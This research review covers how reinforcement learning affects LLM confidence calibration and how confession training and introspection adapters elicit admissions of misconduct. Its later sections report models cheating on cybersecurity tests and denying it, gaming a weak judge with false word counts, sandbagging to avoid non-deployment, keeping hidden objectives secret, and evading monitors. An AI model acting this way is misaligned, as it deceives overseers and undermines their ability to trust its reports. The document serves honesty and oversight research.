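| After training without confidence requests | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| After training with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |

Both versions became more accurate, but ECE improved only in the one that was never asked to state its confidence during training. The pattern was similar across six sets of questions, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Training without confidence requests lowered ECE in 9 of the 12 tests, although Leng and colleagues describe its overall effect as a loss of calibration. Training with confidence requests raised ECE in 9 of the 12 tests and lowered AUROC in 11.

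In the most extreme cases, the reports seem to have become constant. On direct answers to grade-school mathematics, the model trained to state its confidence was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that wrote "10 out of 10" after every answer would get exactly those scores. The results on both object-counting tests also fit this pattern. The changes in Mistral-7B were smaller and less consistent.

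Written confidence degraded more in the version where the reward model scored the text containing it. This is good evidence that scoring a model's report can corrupt it. Confessions are open to the same pressure if the model can fool the judge that rewards them.

Preference training also affects token probabilities. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) used GRPO with ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Leng and colleagues had found to prefer high confidence. After training, the probabilities for the first token of a response were concentrated on fewer options than before. The reward model judged whole responses, so token probabilities can sharpen even when nobody asks the model to state its confidence.

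### What happened to GPT-4

The best-known example of lost calibration concerns token probabilities, although people often cite it as evidence about what models say. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the report compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D with how often each choice was right. The probabilities matched the success rates closely before post-training and much less closely afterward.

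Across the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tested, the model did about equally well before and after RLHF, so higher accuracy did not hide the damage as it did in the mathematics runs. But post-training also includes other steps, such as learning from written examples, and the comparison doesn't show which step caused the damage.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the training steps separately and found that instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, while RLHF had little further effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a conversation, with no further training, added another 2.7 points to ECE. Reinforcement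 learning therefore doesn't explain the whole difference in calibration between a base model and an assistant.

### A reward that uses the probe

Training a model against a probe, a detector that reads its hidden states, can make the probe less reliable. The evidence that probes stay reliable through training comes from models whose training did not involve the probe, so the probes' apparent robustness depends on developers leaving them out of the reward.

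Some of this evidence is encouraging. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of several open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each model they found the direction that separates true statements, such as a city paired with the right country, from false ones. This direction was very similar in the two versions, and the base model's direction also steered the post-trained model.

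The direction for refusals did change, and the base model's version had little effect in the post-trained model, so anyone using a probe for refusals would need to refit it after training. Du and colleagues studied post-training as a whole, and the researchers supplied the true and false statements. The results therefore don't show whether a probe can still detect the model's own mistakes during reinforcement learning.

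Ma and colleagues argue that correctness-only training distorts a model's internal representation. Their evidence is that a classifier they added after GRPO reached an AUROC of only 0.575. However, the classifier read the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not the hidden states. Fan and colleagues added a separate head to a GRPO model, and it still ranked answers well even though its score had played no part in the reward. Much of the information about correctness was evidently still available after training. Nobody measured the same head before training, so we can't tell from its score whether any of that information had been lost.

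### How far the evidence allows a ranking

No study appears to have measured words, token probabilities and a probe before and after the same reinforcement learning run. Ma and colleagues compare words with token probabilities, while Fan and colleagues compare two ways of reading a written number and add the separate head only at the end. Zhao and colleagues, who traced written overconfidence to a small set of components, suggest comparing models at successive stages of training as a next step.

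Written confidence is probably the easiest channel to corrupt, because anything that judges the text can reward it directly. It also lost more of its ability to rank answers in the runs by Ma and colleagues, where AUROC fell by 0.077 for written confidence and 0.047 for token probabilities. This loss is not inevitable, since Fan and colleagues found an improvement. Training that rewards the report for accuracy can even make written confidence the better channel. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a measure based on token probabilities predicted an agent's success better than its written confidence before such training and worse afterward, in all three test environments.

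Token probabilities are the channel most certain to change, since every kind of reward acts on them, but they kept most of their ability to rank answers. Their scale shifts, so an operator who accepted answers scoring above 0.9 before training may find that nearly every answer passes afterward, and would need to reset the threshold using newly graded answers.

Probes and separate heads look the safest, mainly because developers have so far had little reason to reward their scores. The measurements show that a head can work well after reinforcement learning and that one direction in the hidden states survived post-training. They do not show that a probe fitted before a reinforcement learning run stays accurate after it, so the reason to rank probes above token probabilities is based more on how the reward reaches each channel than on a direct comparison.

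## Can a confidence report be trained to be accurate?

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to lower its confidence in a wrong one. Developers can add this incentive by making the reward also depend on the stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the model writes a confidence p after its answer and receives a reward of 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 20%, the rewards are 0.36 and −0.04.

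If the answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is

q × (2p − p²) + (1 − q) × (−p²) = 2pq − p²

The slope of this curve is 2q − 2p, which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The curve therefore peaks at p = q, so the model gets its highest average score by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27.

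### One reward for the answer and the confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same reward in another form, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the confidence, p. A right answer therefore receives 1 − (p − 1)², or 2p − p², and a wrong one receives −p².

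Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't increase such a reward by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being correct, q, the average reward is q², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules would encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Suppose the reward were 1 point for a right answer plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score exactly 0. The deliberately wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Subtracting the squared error instead avoids this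 problem because the penalty can never exceed the 1 point for a right answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that the model often had to guess. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
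| The same model with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| The same model with a second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The scores in the first row are what a model would get by writing 100% after every answer. RLCR corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy, and it did slightly better than a classifier that required running a second model with 7 billion weights. The probe was a weak comparison because it read the final layer, where other studies found calibration to be worse. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

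The reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* had a similar effect on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained confidence reports also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

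The same study compared the reward with simpler remedies. Before training, 88.5% of wrong answers came with a confidence above 50%. Rescaling the confidence scores afterward still left more than half of the wrong answers above 50%. Fine-tuning the model on examples with suitable confidence scores reduced the share to about 8%, but lowered answer accuracy from 24.5% to between 21% and 22%. Training with the reward reduced the share to 3.2% and raised answer accuracy to 27.4%.

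### Separate credit for the answer and the report

The proof that honesty does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy. During training, RLCR gives one score to the whole response, which can reward the wrong part of it. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and seven state 90% confidence while one states 20%. The 20% attempt loses 0.04, while the others each lose 0.81, so it gets about +2.6 after GRPO rescales the scores. Training then makes every token of that attempt more likely, including those in the wrong solution.

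Ma and colleagues argue more generally that an overconfident model can lower its average confidence by producing fewer high-confidence responses. If those responses are right more often than the rest, accuracy falls too.

Their method, DCPO, scores the two parts of a response separately. The score for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the score for confidence affects only the tokens of the confidence number. Using a single combined score instead lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258.

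Later comparisons only partly support this. Three studies trained Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR collection of math problems with each kind of reward. Their tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Accuracy: correctness only / RLCR / DCPO | ECE: correctness only / RLCR / DCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% / 56.5% / 60.8% | 0.372 / 0.139 / 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% / 68.2% / 72.2% | 0.199 / 0.159 / 0.217 |
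| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | 64.2% / 65.3% / 64.7% | 0.315 / 0.145 / 0.122 |

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in two of the three studies. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, however, it was worse calibrated than RLCR and slightly worse calibrated than the model with no reward for confidence. Separate credit seems to protect accuracy in some setups, but it does not reliably improve calibration.

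### What it costs to sample the number

RLCR and DCPO both have the model write its confidence as text. Fan and colleagues prove that this has the two drawbacks mentioned at the start, one of which is the variance of the sampled number.

When a model writes its confidence as a numeral, a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the numeral. The numeral's error therefore has no gradient for training to follow, so training can only reward the numerals the model sampled.

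This is a serious handicap when a model hardly ever writes low numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5. The study also proves that the average push on a value is

push = probability of the value × (its reward − the average reward)

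Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 98% of attempts and 0.30 in the other 2%. The push toward 0.30 is then about 0.008. If the two values were equally common, it would be 0.106, roughly 13 times as large. When the model writes 0.30 only 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts would not include it. GRPO gives a rare value a larger push when it appears, because it divides by the spread of the scores, but it cannot reward a value the model didn't sample.

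In September 2026, two studies reported that stated confidence values stay concentrated even when models are rewarded for calibration. Fan and colleagues measured how many equally common values would produce the same concentration, and found fewer than ten for models trained with RLCR, with DCPO and with no confidence reward. In the other study, on confidence priors, the accuracy of a model trained with RLCR fell by 39.1% from MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

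That study also reports that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, and concludes that the model shifts probability among a few values it uses most often without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in its main results, AUROC averaged over eight sets of mathematical problems was 0.719 for the original model and 0.824 after RLCR. The model therefore does learn something about its mistakes, although concentrating probability on a few values limits what it can learn from the reward.

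### Changing the starting point, or the loss

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of confidence values the model reports before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then select an equal number of examples for each target value, because 61% of the targets before selection are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the selected examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

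When RLCR started from this model, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. On other kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. All five confidence rewards in the study worked better from this starting point. Training can therefore fix much of the problem with written confidence numbers while the model still writes them.

Another approach still has the model report a written number, but doesn't sample that number during training. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds up the squared errors of all the numbers from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the model gives that number. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58. Software can calculate the slope of this loss exactly, and every number contributes to the slope whether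 or not the model wrote it.

This removes sampling noise, but the training signal for each number is still proportional to its probability, so the model is still slow to learn values it rarely gives. The loss is also lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single number nearest the true chance. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B.

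### A readout from two reserved tokens

Fan and colleagues replace the written number altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two new tokens to the vocabulary, H for high confidence and L for low confidence, whose initial vectors are copies of those for the words "high" and "low". The model solves the problem, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its solution, and then reaches a slot where the prompt asks for one of the two tokens. Software ignores which token the model picks and calculates the confidence from their logits:

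c = sigmoid(z_H − z_L)

Training compares c with a target t that mixes two pieces of evidence, a form that Fan and colleagues took from DCPO:

t = γ × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − γ) × (share of the group's answers that are right)

The main experiments use groups of eight attempts and γ = 0.5. The loss is (c − t)², and its slope with respect to the logit difference is

2 × (c − t) × c × (1 − c)

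Suppose the two logits are 2.0 and 0.6. Their difference is 1.4, so the reported confidence c is 0.80. If the answer is wrong and two of the eight attempts are right, the target is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The slope is then about 0.21, and training moves the two logits closer together. If one of the two right answers in the same group had the same logits, its target would be 0.625 and its slope only about 0.06. Both reports are above their targets, but training lowers the confidence in the wrong answer much more strongly.

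Every value of c comes from the same logit difference, so training can move c to any of them in small steps. If the model instead wrote its confidence as a number, training would have to find 0.125 among the possible numerals and make it more likely.

Including the group's success rate in the target reduces its variance for a given question to about a third of what it would be with the answer's own mark alone. But it also biases the target toward the question's average difficulty. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, but its hidden state shows that this particular answer has only a 10% chance of being right. Fan and colleagues derive a formula that puts the ideal report under their target at 0.275 instead of 0.10.

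The correctness mark trains the solution, and the slope above trains the confidence. The analysis earns a reward of 1 − (t − c)², so training favors analyses that lead to an accurate readout. The readout also affects how the model learns to solve problems, because attempts with a large gap between confidence and outcome get more weight in training. In mathematics, an attempt whose gap is 0.3 above the group's average gets 7.5% more weight.

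### What the readout gained

The table gives averages over seven sets of mathematical problems and three training runs. The last two columns use each competing method's digit expectation instead of its sampled number.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, digit expectation | AUROC, digit expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.192 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.163 | 0.852 |
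| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.188 | 0.858 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | – | – |

The digit expectation again improved the ranking but left most of the calibration gap, even in models trained with a reward for accurate confidence. The results were closer on code, where CREDO had an ECE of 0.064 and RLCR had 0.075, a difference within the variation between runs. DCPO's digit expectation ranked answers about as well as CREDO did (0.849 against 0.850), but its ECE was much higher, at 0.152.

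CREDO remained better calibrated than RLCR when models were tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. Models trained on code and tested on mathematics had an ECE of 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR. For models trained on mathematics and tested on code, the figures were 0.138 and 0.228.

CREDO also gave operators far more choice in where to set a threshold. Its scores offered 372 usable thresholds on mathematics, compared with 15 to 22 for the other three methods. On code they offered 932, compared with 10 to 17. DCPO gave its highest score to half of the answers on code, so an operator could not use that score to select the best quarter.

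Fan and colleagues ran further tests to find which part of the method was responsible. Keeping the two tokens but training them only through a reward raised ECE on mathematics from 0.094 to 0.262. Keeping the direct slope but applying it to the digit expectation raised ECE to 0.251 and lowered AUROC from 0.933 to 0.671. Neither the two tokens nor the direct slope was enough by itself. Removing the extra weight on surprising attempts lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%, so that weighting accounted for part of CREDO's gain in accuracy.

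The separate head described earlier came close to CREDO in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106 against CREDO's 0.094, and training the head required no change to the reward. On code, the head did clearly worse, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.052. These comparisons use a single run of each method, and all of Fan and colleagues' experiments use Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion weights.

### A marker during the reasoning

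A score at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* therefore also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while it was still reasoning, so that software could look up documents before the model committed itself. The reward has four levels:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

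If the model has a probability q of being right, its average reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when q is below about 57%. A penalty for using it more than twice discourages the model from repeating it.

After training, the system sent 88.2% of wrong answers to retrieval (576 of 653), up from 15.1% (128 of 848). Wrong answers also made up a larger share of the answers sent to retrieval, rising from 53.5% to 83.2%, so the model had not just learned to mark everything. A small probe on the hidden states around the first marker made the final decision to retrieve, so the marker alone did not produce these results. Across six sets of questions, the marker itself appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers after training, up from 38.0%.

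Accuracy on those six sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the gain probably came from better formatting. The grading used the last line of the response, and before training only 58.9% of responses included the required answer line. About 30% of those responses were right, slightly more than after training.

With retrieval, the marker model answered 40.9% of questions correctly and looked up documents for 61.4% of them. A model trained to write a number at the end did slightly better, answering 41.6% correctly and looking up documents for 48.1%. Always retrieving gave 28.4% correct answers, but the comparison did not include a trained model that always retrieves, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing well when to retrieve.

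### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

The methods described so far train on answers marked right or wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a probe's scores as the training targets instead. The researchers first trained the probe on the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer. They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced every confidence number in them with the probe's score.

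In one response, the model named York as the UK's first European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and at the end. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers then trained the base version of the original model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

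For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions like those in the training data, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. Training on the same kind of responses with their original numbers left ECE at 0.159 and 0.522, so the new numbers caused nearly all of the improvement. Giving every response to a question the average of that question's 20 probe scores lowered ECE further, to 0.012 and 0.099.

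The actual success rate on each question was a more accurate label than the probe's estimate of it, but it worked less well for training. The model trained on it had an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they come from information in the hidden states. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden states don't encode, and the model can only memorize that variation question by question.

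The trained models also inherit the probe's weaknesses. The probe ranked responses to different questions well, but its AUROC was only 0.650 among responses to the same question. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose the same wrong answer to some questions regardless of how the options were ordered. The probe gave those answers an average score of 0.67, and none of the trained models detected them either.

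### A registered failure on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli tried similar training on Gemma 3 4B and published the plan and the criteria for success beforehand. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined the confidence it would learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to train only on the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

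The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, and the criteria set in advance required the project to stop. The filter caused the decline by removing nearly all the questions that the model could not answer. Almost every remaining example therefore had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them by always writing 95%.

In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement. However, the trained model now reported almost only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave 95% and 22.3% of those it gave 5%, so both confidence levels were off by 17 to 18 percentage points. Its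 accuracy remained 7.5 points below that of the original model.

The failure came from a flaw in the training data that the successful experiments with larger models avoided, so it does not contradict their results. It does support the reasoning behind CalibSFT, which balances its targets because a model needs examples of low confidence to learn when to express it.

### Is a calibrated number a faithful one?

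Every reward in this section compares the report with the outcome, not with the model's internal state. A model that has learned which topics it usually gets wrong could earn most of the reward by recognizing the topic, without using anything specific to its current answer. The mixed targets in CREDO, DCPO and CalibSFT encourage this to some degree, because they pull the report toward the average for the question.

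Reading the number from logits doesn't prove that it reflects the model's own confidence. The two reserved tokens have no fixed connection to that confidence before training, and training shapes their probabilities to match outcomes, just as it shapes the words in RLCR. The written analysis doesn't prove it either. When Fan and colleagues removed the analysis, ECE on mathematics changed only from 0.094 to 0.096, although AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.902, so most of the calibration evidently doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives for doubting its answer.

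Training a model to write a confidence number probably teaches it to make better use of a signal it already had. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports that this training changed the model's predictions almost only at the digit itself and left the arrangement of its hidden states nearly the same in every layer. Training a model to use the "uncertain" marker changed the later layers considerably, so the marker seems to require a new signal. These comparisons don't show whether the signal is about the answer or only about the question.

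Probe distillation comes closest to training for faithfulness, because its target is a reading of a hidden state. On the quarter of trivia responses where the original model had been most overconfident relative to the probe, the trained model's numbers differed from the probe's by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on the original numbers. However, the probe read the hidden states of the original reasoning model, while the model trained to state the scores was a different version of it. The trained model may have learned to predict what the probe would have found in the original. To test whether the written number follows the trained model's own state, researchers could fit a new probe to that model, change its hidden state along the probe's direction, and see whether the number changes accordingly.

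A model's final confidence can also be well calibrated but contradict a confidence it gave earlier in its reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained Qwen3-14B with the ConfTuner loss, which gave an ECE of 0.125 on unfamiliar questions, nearly as good as probe distillation. About 22% of responses also included a confidence during the reasoning. In 28.0% of those, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% in the original model and 0.1% after probe distillation. The ConfTuner loss had corrected only the final number.

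## Can a second output make a model admit what it did wrong?

Researchers can score a model's confidence report against the right answer, but most tasks come with no list of the instructions a model will ignore or the shortcuts it will take, so people often ask the model afterward. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried this with five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each had to find a hidden piece of text in a cybersecurity test while staying within set limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs, for example by searching the web for answers. When asked whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The other replies could include both false denials and accurate accounts that didn't call the conduct wrong, and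 either would mislead someone who wanted a yes or a no.

### A report with its own reward

With confessions, OpenAI attempts to train a more honest reply. After the model finishes its answer, it receives another message prompting it to write a two-part report. The first part lists the objectives a good answer should have met, such as the user's instructions, and gives a verdict on each with reasons. The second part covers uncertainties and conflicts, including ambiguous instructions, safety issues and judgment calls.

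Another language model scores the confession for honesty, and its score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. A model that cheats on a programming test keeps the reward for passing and can earn another by admitting that it cheated. If the admission reduced the first reward, training would encourage the model to hide its cheating.

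The judge does not need to know the correct verdict in advance, so OpenAI can train confessions on any task it already uses for reinforcement learning, whereas scoring-rule rewards for confidence require answers marked right or wrong. But the model might learn to fool the judge, as it might with written confidence under preference training.

### When an honest confession earns more

Barak and colleagues do not claim that the judge is impossible to fool. Their argument depends on how often it accepts each kind of confession. Suppose it gives one point to a confession it accepts and nothing to one it rejects. If it accepts honest confessions with probability h and false ones with probability f, those are also the average rewards, so honesty earns more whenever

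h > f

Their example is a hard programming problem that an honest attempt solves 10% of the time, while a trick to pass the tests without solving it works 50% of the time. Training on the main answer will therefore favor the trick. The judge of the confession might also accept a false one half the time, but if it accepts 80% of honest confessions, an honest confession earns 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a false one.

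Barak and colleagues expect h to be high for two reasons. First, a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, for example by showing how its program tricks the tests, and checking one specific claim is easier for the judge than searching a whole answer for faults. Second, misconduct should be easier to prove when it is more serious and deliberate.

This is a hypothesis about what training will favor, and it does not cover every case. Reinforcement learning can reward confessions only if the model sometimes writes them, the same limit that kept models from learning to state low confidence. The argument also does not show that training would favor honesty about faults that are hard to demonstrate. If the judge accepted only 40% of honest confessions to a subtle fault, a lie that worked half the time would receive more reward.

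### A judge that could not count

To test the argument, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this. When a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, even though the counts were wrong. As training continued, the judge got worse at detecting answers that broke the rule.

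The confessions' accuracy about broken rules kept rising over the same period and ended near 100%, although the same judge scored them. In the chef example, the confession correctly reported that the letter described a new sport but did not keep to the word counts, and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. A judge that counts badly can check one sentence more easily than a whole letter.

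The judge might instead have believed every admission, which would have taught the model to report failure every time. The results count against this explanation, because the confessions were also accurate, and more accurate than the task judge, when answers did follow the rule. But a wrong word count is one of the easiest faults to prove. The experiment shows that a judge too weak to grade an answer accurately can still train honest confessions about it when the evidence is this plain. It doesn't show that such a judge could do so for a misleading summary or a biased recommendation.

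### What training changed

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training, on tests that differed from the training tasks. Each test had its own definition of bad behavior, and a separate judge sorted the confessions into five categories.

| Content of the confession | Correct if the model misbehaved | Correct if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| An objective failed because of the bad behavior | Yes | No |
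| The bad behavior occurred, but no objective failed because of it | No | No |
| Unsure whether the bad behavior occurred | No | No |
| No mention of the bad behavior | No | Yes |
| The bad behavior did not occur | No | Yes |

When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most confessions already fell into the last two categories. When it had misbehaved, training made its confessions more likely to name a failed objective. The largest drop was in confessions that mentioned the bad behavior but left open whether it had occurred. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model admitting to behavior that the untrained model had already mentioned as a possibility. This helps someone who scans thousands of reports for failed objectives, but it is a smaller change than turning denials into admissions.

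Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. The test checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, and told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions about sandbagging fell into the first category. The researchers read the missed cases and found that most were borderline, because the confession admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that the purpose was to stay below the limit.

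These confessions accurately described what the model did but only partly explained why. For sandbagging, the purpose is the important part, because an answer key can show that the answers are wrong, but only the reason for them distinguishes sandbagging from a lack of ability.

### Honest mistakes and questions nobody asked

The incentive argument depends on the model having some internal evidence of its misconduct. Barak and colleagues found that confessions are more likely to fail when the model broke an instruction out of confusion. Suppose a user asks for a "biweekly" schedule, meaning one session every two weeks, and the model plans two sessions a week. In its confession, the model would list "biweekly schedule" as an objective and report that it had succeeded. Rewarding honesty would do little to correct this report, because it matches how the model read the instruction. The confession's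 section on ambiguities would help only if the model had noticed that "biweekly" has two meanings.

Confidence reports have the same weakness when the model firmly believes its mistake. A confession may therefore be most useful for detecting deliberate misconduct and least useful for detecting mistakes that the model would repeat if asked again.

The fixed format has another gap. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly about what people ask, but not about what they did not know to ask. For example, a program could follow every instruction but also send the user's files to an outside server. If no listed objective covers privacy, a confession could correctly mark every objective as met. The model could report the problem in the open-ended second part, but nothing in the format prompts it to look for one.

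### Reading the reasoning instead

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal problems that no questionnaire covers. In the chef example, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it would have to approximate. It then labeled the sentences in its answer as if the counts were exact.

Barak and colleagues regard confessions and the chain of thought as complementary. Confession training rewards honesty directly, while ordinary training shapes the chain of thought only to be useful for the task. Confessions also worked for models that wrote no reasoning, which could become more important because visible reasoning is growing less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible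 to monitor are weakening. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

Barak and colleagues made a first comparison of confessions with reasoning, using datasets from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of how well a second model, the monitor, can detect properties of a model's behavior. The full suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. They gave the monitor the confession, either with the chain of thought or in place of it. In many cases a monitor with confessions did worse than one with the chain of thought, but in some cases the confessions improved detection.

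The choice of tests probably explains part of this. Many measure whether a hint or bias influenced the answer. An answer can follow every instruction and still depend on a hint, so a report organized around failed objectives may never mention it. Barak and colleagues suggest that tests of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, would be a better comparison.

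### Small admissions and hidden objectives

A model can also learn to admit faults from written examples, without a judge. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level factual question and was then asked whether its answer was true. Half the answers were false, but the model always replied honestly to the follow-up question.

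The test was much harder than the training. The researchers gave the model an ordinary job and a second objective, with strict orders to keep the second one secret. In one task, it had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, whose flights cost far more. Before training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. After training, it admitted to having one almost every time. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of conversations. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

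The training therefore carried over from admitting a wrong fact to revealing a secret instruction. But that instruction was in the prompt, so the model could report it without any knowledge of its own internal processing. The model was also reporting what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Li and colleagues found that the training did not significantly change how often the model completed the secret objective or evaded a monitor.

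### One adapter for hundreds of altered models

A hidden tendency is harder to report when it comes from training, because no text in the conversation describes it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an adapter to report such tendencies, using copies of a model altered to have known habits. They made 682 copies, mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories. One copy introduced extra errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, while others gave unsafe advice about fire or always chose the cheapest house.

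At each training step, the software attaches the adapter to several copies, asks each about its unusual habits, and adjusts only the adapter to reduce

loss = −log p(correct description | question, copy + adapter)

For the spelling copy, the correct description is "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". Two copies can receive the same question but need different descriptions, so the adapter has to draw on the weights that produce each habit, which differ between the copies. In a further round of training, a judge scored the adapter's reports on copies held back from the first round, which trained the adapter to favor accurate reports over invented ones.

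The main test was *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to them. An automated investigator questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter's lead is modest, and a person who did not know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

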